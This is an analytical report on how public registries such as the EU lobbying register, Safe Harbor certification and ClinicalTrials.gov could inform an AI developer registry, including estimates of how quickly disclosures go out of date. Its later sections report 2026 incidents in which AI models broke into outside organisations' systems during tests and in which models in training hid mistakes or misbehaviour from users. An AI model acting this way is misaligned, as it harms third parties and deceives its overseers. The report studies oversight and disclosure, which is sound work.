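A company reports its lobbying costs for its last completed financial year. Suppose Ostrel's financial year ends on December 31 and it updates its entry every June 1. Its June 2026 update gives its costs for 2025, and that figure stays on the website until June 2027. By then, Ostrel's spending from January 2025 is 29 months old. If Ostrel updated its entry every December 30 instead, that spending would be almost three years old before a newer figure replaced it.

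The agreement partly makes up for this delay by requiring a company to list any lobbying firm it currently employs, even one hired after its last financial year ended. Readers can therefore see a new relationship long before they learn what it costs.

The delay matters when watchdogs use the figures to explain current events. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that the technology sector's lobbying budgets rose 16%, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, mostly because large companies spent more. The group connects this increase with the EU's proposal to regulate general-purpose AI, which became more urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But most entries available in 2023 probably described spending in 2022. Much of the increase therefore probably came before the argument over ChatGPT, although companies may already have been lobbying on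 earlier drafts of the AI Act.

The brackets also hide changes in spending. A company that went from €8 million to €8.9 million would stay in the same bracket, and one that went from €10 million to €30 million would stay in the highest. Companies list the laws they want to influence but don't divide their costs among them, so nobody can work out from the register how much a company spent on the AI Act.

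Records of meetings are a useful check on what lobbyists declare because they come from officials. The Commission's decision-makers must publish minutes within two weeks, and members of Parliament must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. But *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting*, by The Good Lobby, a group that campaigns for fairer lobbying, found that many members describe meetings only as an "exchange of views" or something equally vague. They also often fail to link a meeting to the right entry on the register, which makes it harder to find companies whose declared spending looks too low for the number of meetings they had.

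### What a frontier developer would lose

No published proposal for an AI registry appears to use the EU's Transparency Register as a model. The closest is probably the 2023 plan by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, which the Carnegie Endowment published. De-registration under that plan would have shut a developer out of its entire market, whereas a lobbyist removed from the Transparency Register loses only access to the EU institutions.

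Suppose the EU set up an AI registry with the same sanction. Ostrel falsely claims that outsiders tested its newest model, and the authority strikes it off for two years. Ostrel could still train and sell models, but its staff would lose their passes to Parliament and could no longer meet commissioners or managers, speak at Parliament's events or hold certain seats on the Commission's expert groups.

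The ban's effect on Ostrel would depend on its timing. If it fell during the Commission's review of its threshold for systemic risk, Ostrel's rivals could argue for a figure that suited them, while Ostrel would have to rely on written submissions and sympathetic members of Parliament. In a quiet period, the ban might have little effect.

Ostrel could get around part of the ban by working through a trade association. The 2021 agreement treats what a company does exclusively on behalf of an association as the association's own activity, so Ostrel could still present its arguments to officials in the association's name. Hiring a consultancy wouldn't work if the rules matched the lobbying code, which requires both the client and the consultancy to be on the register.

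Even if Ostrel were banned from lobbying, the AI Office could still demand documents from it, because answering a specific request for information isn't lobbying. An AI registry could preserve this kind of supervision by withdrawing a dishonest developer's access while still requiring it to file.

Losing access looks like a weak deterrent compared with the profits from a frontier model. If Ostrel spends €3 million a year on lobbying, access is presumably worth at least that much to it, or €6 million over a two-year ban. It could be worth far more if a single clause in a new law would save the company a large sum. But if honest testing meant a costly delay to its next release, Ostrel might well prefer to risk the ban. A foreign developer that never sends anyone to Brussels would lose nothing from a ban.

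## Data-transfer certification and clinical trial registration

Two American registries, one of companies that promise to follow European data protection rules and one of clinical trials, are older than the EU's lobbying register. Researchers have measured compliance with both by checking every entry the rules covered.

### A self-certified list for data transfers

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. The EU decided that US law didn't, so the US Department of Commerce and the EU created Safe Harbor, which took effect in November 2000. *FTC takes additional safe harbor related enforcement actions* (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2009) explains that an American company could receive European data lawfully if it certified to the department that it followed seven privacy principles. The company had to recertify every year, and the department kept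 a list of current members.

Nobody checked a company's promise before the company joined. If the company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against it for misleading the public. But a company without a public privacy policy had arguably made no promise for the FTC to enforce.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, mainly because of US government surveillance. A third version, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since July 2023 and keeps self-certification and yearly renewal.

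### What Galexia counted in 2008

In *The US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2008) audited the list for the Australian consultancy Galexia. He downloaded all 1,597 entries on October 17, 2008, looked up each company's privacy policy, and eliminated entries that failed a series of simple tests.

| Test | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | None | 1,597 |
| Not a duplicate or test file, and collects European data | 26 | 1,571 |
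| Certification is current | 462 | 1,109 |
| Any online privacy policy can be reached and mentions Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 |
| Policy names an independent body for complaints | 279 | 646 |
| Consumers can afford that body | 107 | 539 |
| Bodies and privacy programmes it names exist and count it as a member | 34 | 505 |
| Anyone can read the policy without a password or request | 151 | 354 |
| No unauthorised seal or claim of government certification | 6 | 348 |

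Fewer than a third of the current members passed. The affordability test removed companies whose chosen arbitrators charged up to $1,200 an hour, which few consumers would pay to settle a privacy complaint.

The tests covered only one of the seven principles, and Connolly couldn't see how companies handled data, so the true level of compliance may have been lower. But the test for public access was quite strict, since a company that certified only its own employees' data might reasonably keep its policy on an internal website. Even if all 151 companies that failed this test had complied, the number of compliant companies would have been about 500, under half of the current members.

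The list was also out of date. The department had marked 342 entries as "not current" but missed another 136 whose renewal date had passed. That same month, it claimed that nearly 1,700 organisations had certified, about 600 more than the number of current members.

Connolly found another 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. More than half of these claims were over a year old, and the oldest dated from June 2003. Private seals offered little protection, since 36 of the 206 were also accredited by a private Safe Harbor programme.

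The plan by McKernon and colleagues to have customers check whether an AI model is registered will work only if somebody keeps the list current. Under data-transfer certification, a customer who relied on a company's website could have believed one of the 206 false claims, and one who consulted the official list could have been misled by one of the 136 lapsed entries.

### Cases over false claims of membership

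Connolly found no sign that the authorities had acted against false claims. World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* later reported no evidence that the department had ever audited the framework.

In 2009, the FTC brought cases against six former Safe Harbor members that had let their certification lapse but still claimed to belong, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. The law firm mentions Galexia's audit but says it is unclear what prompted the FTC to investigate. In January 2014, the FTC settled with twelve more companies. *FTC targets multiple industries in international safe harbor enforcement actions* explains why the agency cares about such claims: consumers are more likely to rely on a certification because they think somebody has verified it.

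A false claim of membership is much easier to prove than a member's mishandling of data, because an official only has to compare the company's website with the list. Even so, the FTC's early cases were few compared with the 206 false claims that Connolly had documented.

Compliance seems to have improved somewhat. Galexia told the European Parliament in 2013 that compliance and enforcement had improved since its first report, although false claims remained common. According to IAPP's *The plain truth about safe harbor*, the European Commission estimated that about 10% of companies claiming to meet the Safe Harbor standards did so falsely. IAPP attributes the Commission's toughest criticism to the lack of official scrutiny when companies joined.

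In 2008, false claimants had made up about 16% of all false claimants and current members combined. The two estimates may be based on different methods, so the fall could be smaller than it looks. The effect of the FTC's cases is also hard to separate from that of Galexia's publicity, because both came in the same few years.

### Checks before and after listing

Under the Data Privacy Framework, the Department of Commerce checks applications before it adds companies to the list. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) describes the procedure:

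1. The company applies and submits a draft privacy policy.
2. A member of the department's staff checks the draft and asks the complaints body it names whether the company has registered there.
3. If everything is in order, the company may publish the policy.
4. The department confirms the certification and adds the company to the list. From that date, the company can use the framework to receive European data.

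These steps should catch many of the failures in Galexia's table, including missing policies and false claims about complaints bodies. By July 2024, the department had certified more than 2,800 companies and rejected 33 applications. The department usually helps companies correct their applications, so the low number of rejections doesn't mean that applicants made few mistakes.

Renewal is also stricter. The department sends reminders a month, two weeks and one day before a certification expires. If a company lets its certification lapse, the department moves the company to a public list of inactive members and publishes the reason. It then asks whether the company wants to return and, if so, whether it kept following the principles in the meantime.

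A company that withdraws must either delete or return the European data it holds, keep applying the principles to it and confirm this every year, or protect it in another way, such as with standard contracts. An AI registry could use a similar rule, because a developer that leaves the registry still has its models. Standard contracts weaken the threat of removal, since a company can often use them to keep receiving European data.

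The department did much less to check companies after listing them. In the framework's first year, it relied mainly on occasional searches of the web and social media. It found no compliance problems and referred no companies to the FTC. Searches like these can find a missing policy, but they reveal little about what a company does with people's data.

The department received no complaints, and neither did the panel of European regulators that more than half of the members had chosen to handle disputes. One private complaints body, BBB National Programs, received 87 complaints from people in the EU, but only two were eligible. Another, VeraSafe, received 26, of which six were eligible. The European Commission suspected that many people didn't know their rights or how to use them.

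The FTC received a few complaints that mentioned the framework, but two concerned inactive members, two concerned companies outside it, and one didn't involve European data. By October 2024, the agency had issued no decisions enforcing the framework but was investigating several members.

The department planned to automate its compliance checks. Hunton's *EDPB adopts first report under Data Privacy Framework* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which represents national privacy regulators, broadly welcomed the new certification process. But DataGuidance's *EDPB adopts report on Commission adequacy decision of EU-US DPF* notes the board's view that automated checks can only complement other monitoring, not replace it. Software could repeat much of Galexia's audit every week by looking for broken links, lapsed certifications and missing names, but it couldn't tell whether a company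 was keeping its promises.

Checking companies before they join looks like the most promising measure tried since 2008, because it addresses the faults that Galexia found. But nobody appears to have repeated Galexia's full count on the new list, so the effect of these checks is still unmeasured.

### The duty to report trial results

ClinicalTrials.gov is the US government's public registry of medical studies and the largest trial registry in the world. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the main responsibility for enforcement.

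A 2007 law requires a trial's *sponsor*, the person or organisation in charge of it, to post the results within a year of the *primary completion date*. That is when researchers take the last measurement needed for the main outcome. The duty covers most trials of drugs and medical devices with a connection to the United States, but not the earliest drug trials or small feasibility studies of devices (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*). Sponsors submit tables that describe the participants, outcomes and any harmful effects.

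Clinical trial registration is meant to stop sponsors from hiding disappointing results. If doctors see mostly the successful trials of a drug, they will think it works better than it does.

Officials took almost a decade to clarify which trials the law covered. Their detailed rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later.

### How many sponsors report on time

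In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured compliance with the new rule. They downloaded the entire registry on September 16, 2019 and used its 316,342 entries to work out which trials were due to report results. They excluded trials that the law didn't cover, those not yet due, and 666 with official permission to report late, which left 4,209 trials.

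Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of these 4,209 trials on time (40.9%) and for 2,686 either on time or late (63.8%), leaving 1,523 with no results. The share reported on time stopped rising in July 2018. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, only 59 days over the limit.

Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view* gives reporting rates of 50% for trials with an industry sponsor and 34% for those with a non-industry sponsor. Trials run by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4%. After DeVito and colleagues adjusted for other differences, sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest. The researchers suggest that experience and good internal procedures help. However, overdue industry trials were more likely to stay unreported than overdue non-industry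 trials.

The study didn't examine the quality of the results or whether sponsors had published them elsewhere. Results missing from the registry may still be public. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 and found registry results for 46% of them and journal articles for 69%.

The registry is unusually easy for outsiders to audit because each entry gives the trial's completion date, from which anyone can work out when the results are due. The law also holds sponsors to what they enter, even if it is wrong or out of date. A sponsor that forgets to record a trial's extension can therefore be in breach of the duty to report, so it has a strong reason to keep its entry current. An AI registry could copy this rule by making developers file the dates from which their later duties run.

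A more recent figure is only a little better. In April 2026, the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials probably covered by the law had no posted results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The figure in the Lancet study was 36.2%, though the two analyses may have counted trials differently. The new figure also doesn't show how many sponsors met the deadline.

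### Daily fines that nobody has paid

The FDA can fine sponsors that don't report, but it has to warn them twice first. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) explains that each warning gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. The maximum fine is $10,000 for all violations in a case, plus $10,000 for each day the sponsor fails to correct them after the second period ends. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts.

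Suppose a sponsor's results were due on March 1, 2026. The FDA sends a first, private warning on June 1 and a public Notice of Noncompliance on July 1. The second 30-day period ends on July 31. If the sponsor still hasn't reported them by November 8, 100 days later, the FDA could fine it up to $1.01 million before adjustment for inflation.

The FDA hadn't collected a single fine by April 2026, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have produced more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. An FDA official had told them the year before that the agency preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on the trials that mattered most for public health. The FDA's basic daily maximum is ten times New York's daily fine for AI developers, so setting a larger fine isn't enough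 if the regulator doesn't collect it.

The FDA rarely issues even warnings. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 private warnings in 13 years and eight public notices since 2021. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reports two more notices in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex. On March 30, the FDA had also sent reminders, an extra step before formal warnings, to more than 2,200 sponsors responsible for over 3,000 trials. It isn't yet clear how many sponsors posted results in response.

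#### What made sponsors comply

Public notices seem to work on the sponsors that receive them. The drug company Acceleron had published a cancer trial's results behind a journal's paywall in 2019 but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened to fine it. Another company, Ocugen, submitted its missing results within the 30 days it had left. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed response letters for six of the eight notices by July 2026. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) also describes the notices as highly successful.

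A notice both names a sponsor publicly and threatens it with a fine, so these cases don't show whether the publicity or the threat matters more. The private warnings could help answer this if researchers could see who received one and what they did next. But the FDA doesn't post them, as Chapman learned from a talk by one of its compliance directors. UAEM petitioned the agency to publish them and argued, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024), that the attention could make enforcement more effective.

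Publicity without an official threat has a weaker record. The FDA doesn't track compliance publicly, so Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials and their sponsors. DeVito and colleagues put their method online in February 2018, and on-time reporting levelled off five months later. The website may have prompted individual sponsors to report, but it evidently didn't solve the problem of overdue results.

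Universities might fear losing funding more than being fined. The NIH can withhold grants from researchers who haven't reported earlier trials. Yet non-industry sponsors, many of which depend on public grants, reported on time less often than companies did. Either the NIH rarely withheld grants for this reason or researchers didn't expect it to.

Automatic checks can find missing results. The Oxford team built software that identifies overdue trials from the registry's data, and the FDA's mass reminder in March shows that the agency can also identify them in bulk. The main obstacle is therefore enforcement. Since nobody has paid a fine, there is no evidence from the registry on whether fines would work if the FDA imposed them.

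### A dozen developers instead of thousands of registrants

The comparison with AI is weakest on the number of registrants. The FDA has issued about one public notice for every 300 of the trials in its March reminder, so a sponsor can reasonably expect to go unnoticed. The Department of Commerce already assigns a staff member to each company that applies to join the Data Privacy Framework. An AI agency would have perhaps a dozen registrants, so it couldn't plausibly claim it lacked time to notice a late form.

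Frontier developers also resemble large, experienced trial sponsors more than small ones. They have lawyers and compliance staff, so they will probably submit routine forms on time far more often than the 41% in the Lancet study. Public naming may also affect them more, because a missing safety report from OpenAI would make the news, while a university with an overdue trial is one of more than 2,200 such sponsors.

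But these advantages apply mainly to checking whether a developer has filed at all. Galexia and the Oxford team could audit thousands of entries because the evidence was public. Outsiders could likewise check whether one of California's transparency reports accompanies each new frontier model, but they couldn't check whether developers had filed the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. Neither audit tested the harder question for AI, whether registrants told the truth.

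Compliance rates are also less useful when the group is small. If eleven of twelve developers complied, the rate would be 92%, which would be excellent for clinical trials, but the twelfth might have hidden evidence that its most capable model could escape its controls. An AI agency therefore can't rely on a high average or on checking a sample of developers each year.

Having few registrants may also make officials more reluctant to punish them. The FDA sent its first eight public notices mostly to small companies, along with two doctors and a foundation, and still hasn't fined any of them. A frontier developer has far more money for lawyers, so an agency that deals with the same dozen companies every month could know which one had broken the rules and still hesitate to act.

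## How out of date disclosed information becomes

The share of time a truthful entry is out of date depends on how fast the facts change and how soon the developer must report a change. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of this share. The 2026 incidents, in which AI models got into outside organisations' systems during tests, show how long disclosure took in practice.

### The share of time an entry is current

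Suppose Ostrel, the imaginary developer, makes an average of r significant changes a year to its best model and updates its registry entry every T years. The entry is current if nothing it describes has changed since the last update.

1. If changes come at random moments and at a steady average rate, the probability that none comes in a period of t years is e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718.
2. Somebody who reads the entry on a random day is equally likely to arrive at any point between two refreshes, so the time since the last refresh can be anything from 0 to T.
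3. The average of e^(-rt) over that range is the area under the curve, (1 - e^(-rT))/r, divided by T. The entry is therefore current for a share of the time equal to (1 - e^(-rT))/(rT).

With four changes a year and a refresh every six months, rT is 2 and e^(-2) is 0.135, so the share is 0.865/2, or about 43%.

Some rules require an update within a set time after each change instead of on a fixed cycle. If Ostrel always files d years after a change, its entry describes the facts as they stood d years ago. The entry is current if nothing has changed since then, and the probability of that is e^(-rd). For a 30-day deadline, d is 0.082 and the probability is 72%.

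| When the developer files | One change in five years | Four changes a year | Twelve changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 82% | 12.5% | 4% |
| Every year | 91% | 25% | 8% |
| Every six months | 95% | 43% | 17% |
| Every three months | 98% | 63% | 32% |
| 30 days after each change | 98% | 72% | 37% |
| 14 days after each change | 99% | 86% | 63% |

A reasonable guess is that a company's name or address changes once every five years. At that rate, an entry renewed every two years, as New York requires, would be correct more than four-fifths of the time, even if the developer reported nothing in between. The list of large shareholders will change more often at a private company that raises money every year, but New York and Illinois also require a new statement after a material change. Outdated information is therefore a minor problem for the registries those states have created.

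Out-of-date information would be a serious problem for a registry of what models can do. If Ostrel described its best model every two years and changed the model four times a year, the description would be out of date seven-eighths of the time. With the twice-yearly reviews that McKernon and colleagues proposed for their model registry, the description would still be out of date more than half the time.

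These figures generously assume that Ostrel files on time, tells the truth, and describes the facts as they are on the day it files. Sponsors of clinical trials reported only 41% of their results on time. New York's quarterly summaries can be a month old when they arrive, and multiplying the share for a three-month cycle (63%) by the share for a 30-day delay (72%) gives about 46%.

Another assumption may make the registry look less current than it is: the formula counts an entry as out of date after a single change, even if most of its fields are still right. The figure of four changes a year is a guess at how often a frontier model changes in ways officials would care about.

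These figures also depend on the assumption that changes come at random. If a company changes its model exactly every three months, and files every three months at some arbitrary point in between, its entry is current only 50% of the time on average, compared with 63% if the changes are random. A company that can choose its filing date could file the day before each release, which would meet every deadline but leave its entry almost always out of date. It is safer to tie the filing to the release itself, as the state laws do with transparency reports.

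### How long disclosure took in 2026

The formula also assumes that Ostrel knows when something has changed. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all went some time without knowing what their own models had done.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Authority told | Public learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI, reviewing old tests |
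| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | No date reported | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | July 24 | No date reported | July 30 | Anthropic, reviewing old tests |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Yes, but no date reported | September 18 | Irregular, a testing firm, told Google |
| OpenAI, six reports of misbehaving models | One in October 2025 | Several on May 25, others on July 9 and August 9 | No date reported | September 16 | OpenAI |

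The Medicare case has the fullest record because a minister released almost 100 pages of government correspondence in November after a senator asked for it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from those pages. OpenAI took about 55 days to notice that one of its models had gained access to non-public files, and another 29 days to tell Australia. The public found out two weeks after that. More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

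OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its first notice, the email of September 10, was still wrong on a point any security team would want to know about. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for ministers repeated this eight days later. But the company's public statement at the end of the month said that the model had retrieved credentials, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

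OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1 but didn't mention the matter, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a Guardian report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as telling a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

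Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff at the agency responsible for Medicare checked once a day. They opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A registry's list of developer contacts wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI evidently didn't know, or didn't try to find out, whom to call in the government.

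Anthropic was much quicker once it started looking. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* says that Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and found the incidents the next day. It informed the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30, although Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, notes that it had not yet reached one of the three. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went unnoticed for nearly all of the delay before disclosure. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, report that Anthropic admitted it could have done more to review its logs.

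Much of the delay at Google came after the company knew about the incidents. Irregular, which ran the tests for several developers, told Google in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google had notified authorities and made sure the three affected companies knew. Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The model had stopped by itself in each case, which counts in Google's favour. But if a company publishes only when its safeguards fail, outsiders can't check its opinion that they worked.

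Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that raised the alarm itself, announcing that it had detected an intrusion (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). OpenAI later said it took four more days to work out that its agents were probably responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. An authority that relied on victims' complaints would have heard about few of these cases.

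### What a legal deadline would have changed

Probably no state deadline applied to any of the break-ins. New York's and Illinois's rules don't start until 2027. California's law, SB 53, was in force, but The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt, and nobody was. In Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls it a mistake that the law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

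Another OpenAI case comes closer to California's definition, which covers deception that injures nobody, but only if the model deceives its developer and materially raises catastrophic risk. On July 9, the company discovered that models in training had written instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users. It published this 69 days later, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

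If all of the break-ins had counted as reportable, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident sooner. It had recorded the incident by August 12, so California's 15-day deadline would have passed by August 27, and a 72-hour deadline like New York's by August 15. OpenAI would have reported two weeks earlier under California's rule and almost four weeks earlier under a 72-hour rule. Neither rule would have shortened the 55 days before August 12, because the reporting period would not have begun.

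The report would also have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the Australian government. SB 53 doesn't require the office to warn victims, so Australia could still have been waiting to be notified by email.

The deadlines would have made little difference to Anthropic, which told the public within six days of finding the incidents, well within a 15-day limit. A legal deadline might have made Google report to an authority sooner, but the public would still have had to wait for the newspaper's story, because the state laws keep incident reports confidential.

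OpenAI now has its own publication deadlines. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI released on September 16 with the six reports, covers models that act against their instructions or safety constraints. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, go on a slow track with no fixed time limit. The Medicare incident would almost certainly have gone on the slow track. The framework is therefore quickest for cases that affect nobody outside the company.

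OpenAI has also asked for stricter law, as Constantin (2026) reported on August 24 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. By then OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident, and Australia did not learn of it for another 17 days. The people who wrote to California may not have known about the incident, but evidently one part of a company can support mandatory reporting while another delays a report.

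Faster detection would have saved more time than any of these deadlines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, the 55 days could have been cut to hours. Because a company isn't late in reporting an incident it hasn't noticed, a reporting deadline gives developers no reason to install such monitoring and may give them a small reason not to.

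### Models that the public never hears about

The model in the Medicare case was an experimental internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. One of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was also an internal research model not intended for release. Neither would ever have needed a transparency report, because the state laws require one only at deployment.

Suppose Ostrel finishes a model in January, uses it to write its own software, and releases it in October. The public gets its first document about the model nine months after Ostrel began to rely on it. If Ostrel instead decides in June to keep the model in-house, the public gets no document. T in the formula then has no upper limit, and the share of time for which the public has an accurate picture of Ostrel's best model falls towards zero.

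A developer's own habits can also make disclosures out of date. OpenAI admitted that it had often held back findings about misbehaving models until it could collect several in one report or include them in a new model's system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that one of the six cases disclosed in September dated from October 2025, so the public learned of it about 11 months later. Under OpenAI's new framework, publication no longer has to wait for a release, but the framework is voluntary.

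The confidential summaries of internal-use risk fill only part of the gap. They cover catastrophic risk, and a developer could reasonably decide that access to some health statistics was unrelated to it. They are also slow. Under New York's timetable, an incident that a developer discovered in August would go in the third-quarter summary, due on October 30, seven weeks after Australia got its belated email.

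The organisations in the table weren't customers of the models that got into their systems, and some of those models had no customers at all. A developer might still argue that a model without customers can't harm any customers, but that argument is weaker than it was before 2026. Internal tests can also run with fewer safeguards than a public product has, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did, so the period before release may be when outsiders most need to know that a model exists.

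### What old records are good for

A defender of slow registries can reply that most uses of a record don't require it to be current. A court wants to know what a company knew and said on the day of an accident. Researchers can study last year's failures, and a filing delay rarely holds up legislators, who usually take longer to write a law than a developer takes to file a form.

The incidents of 2026 support this reply quite well. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 old test runs. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of what it called "billions" of runs, and Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company was examining tests as far back as November 2025. The Australian task force considering whether anyone committed an offence needs the dates in June, August and September, however late they arrived. The incidents have also strengthened the case for the AI safety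 legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027.

But most of this work relied on test logs inside the companies. The state laws' five-year retention rule covers published documents that developers redact, not test logs. A developer that deleted its logs after a month would have had nothing to review in July. For liability and research, a duty to keep logs could matter more than more frequent filing.

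Old filings are useful for these purposes only if the registry keeps them. To judge whether Ostrel lied in March, a court needs the entry as it stood in March. If Ostrel has since overwritten that entry, the new version doesn't help, even if it is accurate. The EU's lobbying register had a similar fault with organisations that re-registered. A registry that stores every version with its date keeps much of its value for courts and researchers even when the latest version is months out of date.

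Old records come too late to warn anybody, though. Irregular said that the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in its tests all came from the same problem. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and Google's in May. If Anthropic had noticed in April and told Irregular within three days, as it did in July, Irregular could have warned its other clients before Google's model got into three companies' systems.

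## Whether complaints can supply the evidence for enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic found several of their models' 2026 break-ins by searching their own test logs. But a developer that has deliberately broken a disclosure rule is unlikely to report it, so the authority needs evidence from its own inspections or from complaints.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these two methods police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, officials examine a sample of cases on their own initiative, which for a registry means monitoring. A fire alarm is a set of rules and procedures that lets outsiders report a problem, and officials act when somebody does. Other scholars thought the US Congress neglected its supervision of federal agencies because it did so little routine checking. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that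 Congress had rationally chosen fire alarms instead.

Fire alarms require less work from officials because the people affected do the searching, and the prospect of a complaint can deter some misconduct. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes on the article, gives two reasons why alarms can also work better. Laws often state their goals so vaguely that violations are hard to detect until somebody complains. A complaint also identifies the person or agency concerned, which a patrol might not.

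In an AI registry, the authority takes the place of Congress and the developer takes the place of the agency. The argument about vague rules still applies. The ambiguity in OpenAI's safety framework became a public issue only after the Midas Project accused the company of violating the framework. The argument about cost applies only if someone outside the developer can see the breach. A farmer knows when an agency has refused them a subsidy, but if Ostrel, the imaginary developer, skips a safety test, nobody outside the company is notified.

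### Which breaches outsiders can see

| Breach | Rivals | Customers | Researchers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public document is missing | Yes | Yes, if they look | Yes | Yes |
| A statement about testing is false | Perhaps, if they hire someone who knows | Rarely | Sometimes, by testing the released model | Those close to the tests |
| The developer hides an internal incident | Very rarely | Only if they are victims and notice | Very rarely | Those who saw the logs or took part in the response |

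Complaints are ideal for enforcing a duty to publish a document, because a complainant can prove the breach with just two links, one to the developer's product page and one to its published reports. But if a confidential summary is missing, only the office that should have received it can notice.

False statements about testing are harder to detect. If researchers get a released model to do something the developer said it would refuse, that doesn't prove the developer never ran a test, because the test may have been poor or the model may have changed since. An outside evaluator named in the report could deny having done the work, but if Ostrel names nobody, a false statement is much less likely to be exposed.

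Customers are numerous, but they help less than one might expect because they mostly complain about faults that hurt them. A business will complain if Ostrel's model refuses a legitimate request, but a criminal will not report getting useful hacking advice from it.

Outsiders are least likely to see an internal incident. Even the victims may not notice, as happened with Anthropic's break-ins. Apart from the developer's management, the people who know are mostly its employees and contractors.

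### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on financial fraud gives some idea of how often insiders speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds, drawn from securities lawsuits filed against American companies between 1996 and 2004. The sample includes only companies with at least $750 million in assets and excludes suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light.

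In 152 cases, the company's own management and board had not been the ones to expose the fraud. The shares for these cases were:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share | Equivalent for a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Employees |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | None unless the developer's shares are traded |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Few unless the developer's shares are traded |
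| Journalists | 13% | Journalists |
| Industry regulators | 13% | State AI offices and the EU's AI Office |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | The SEC, if the developer has issued securities |

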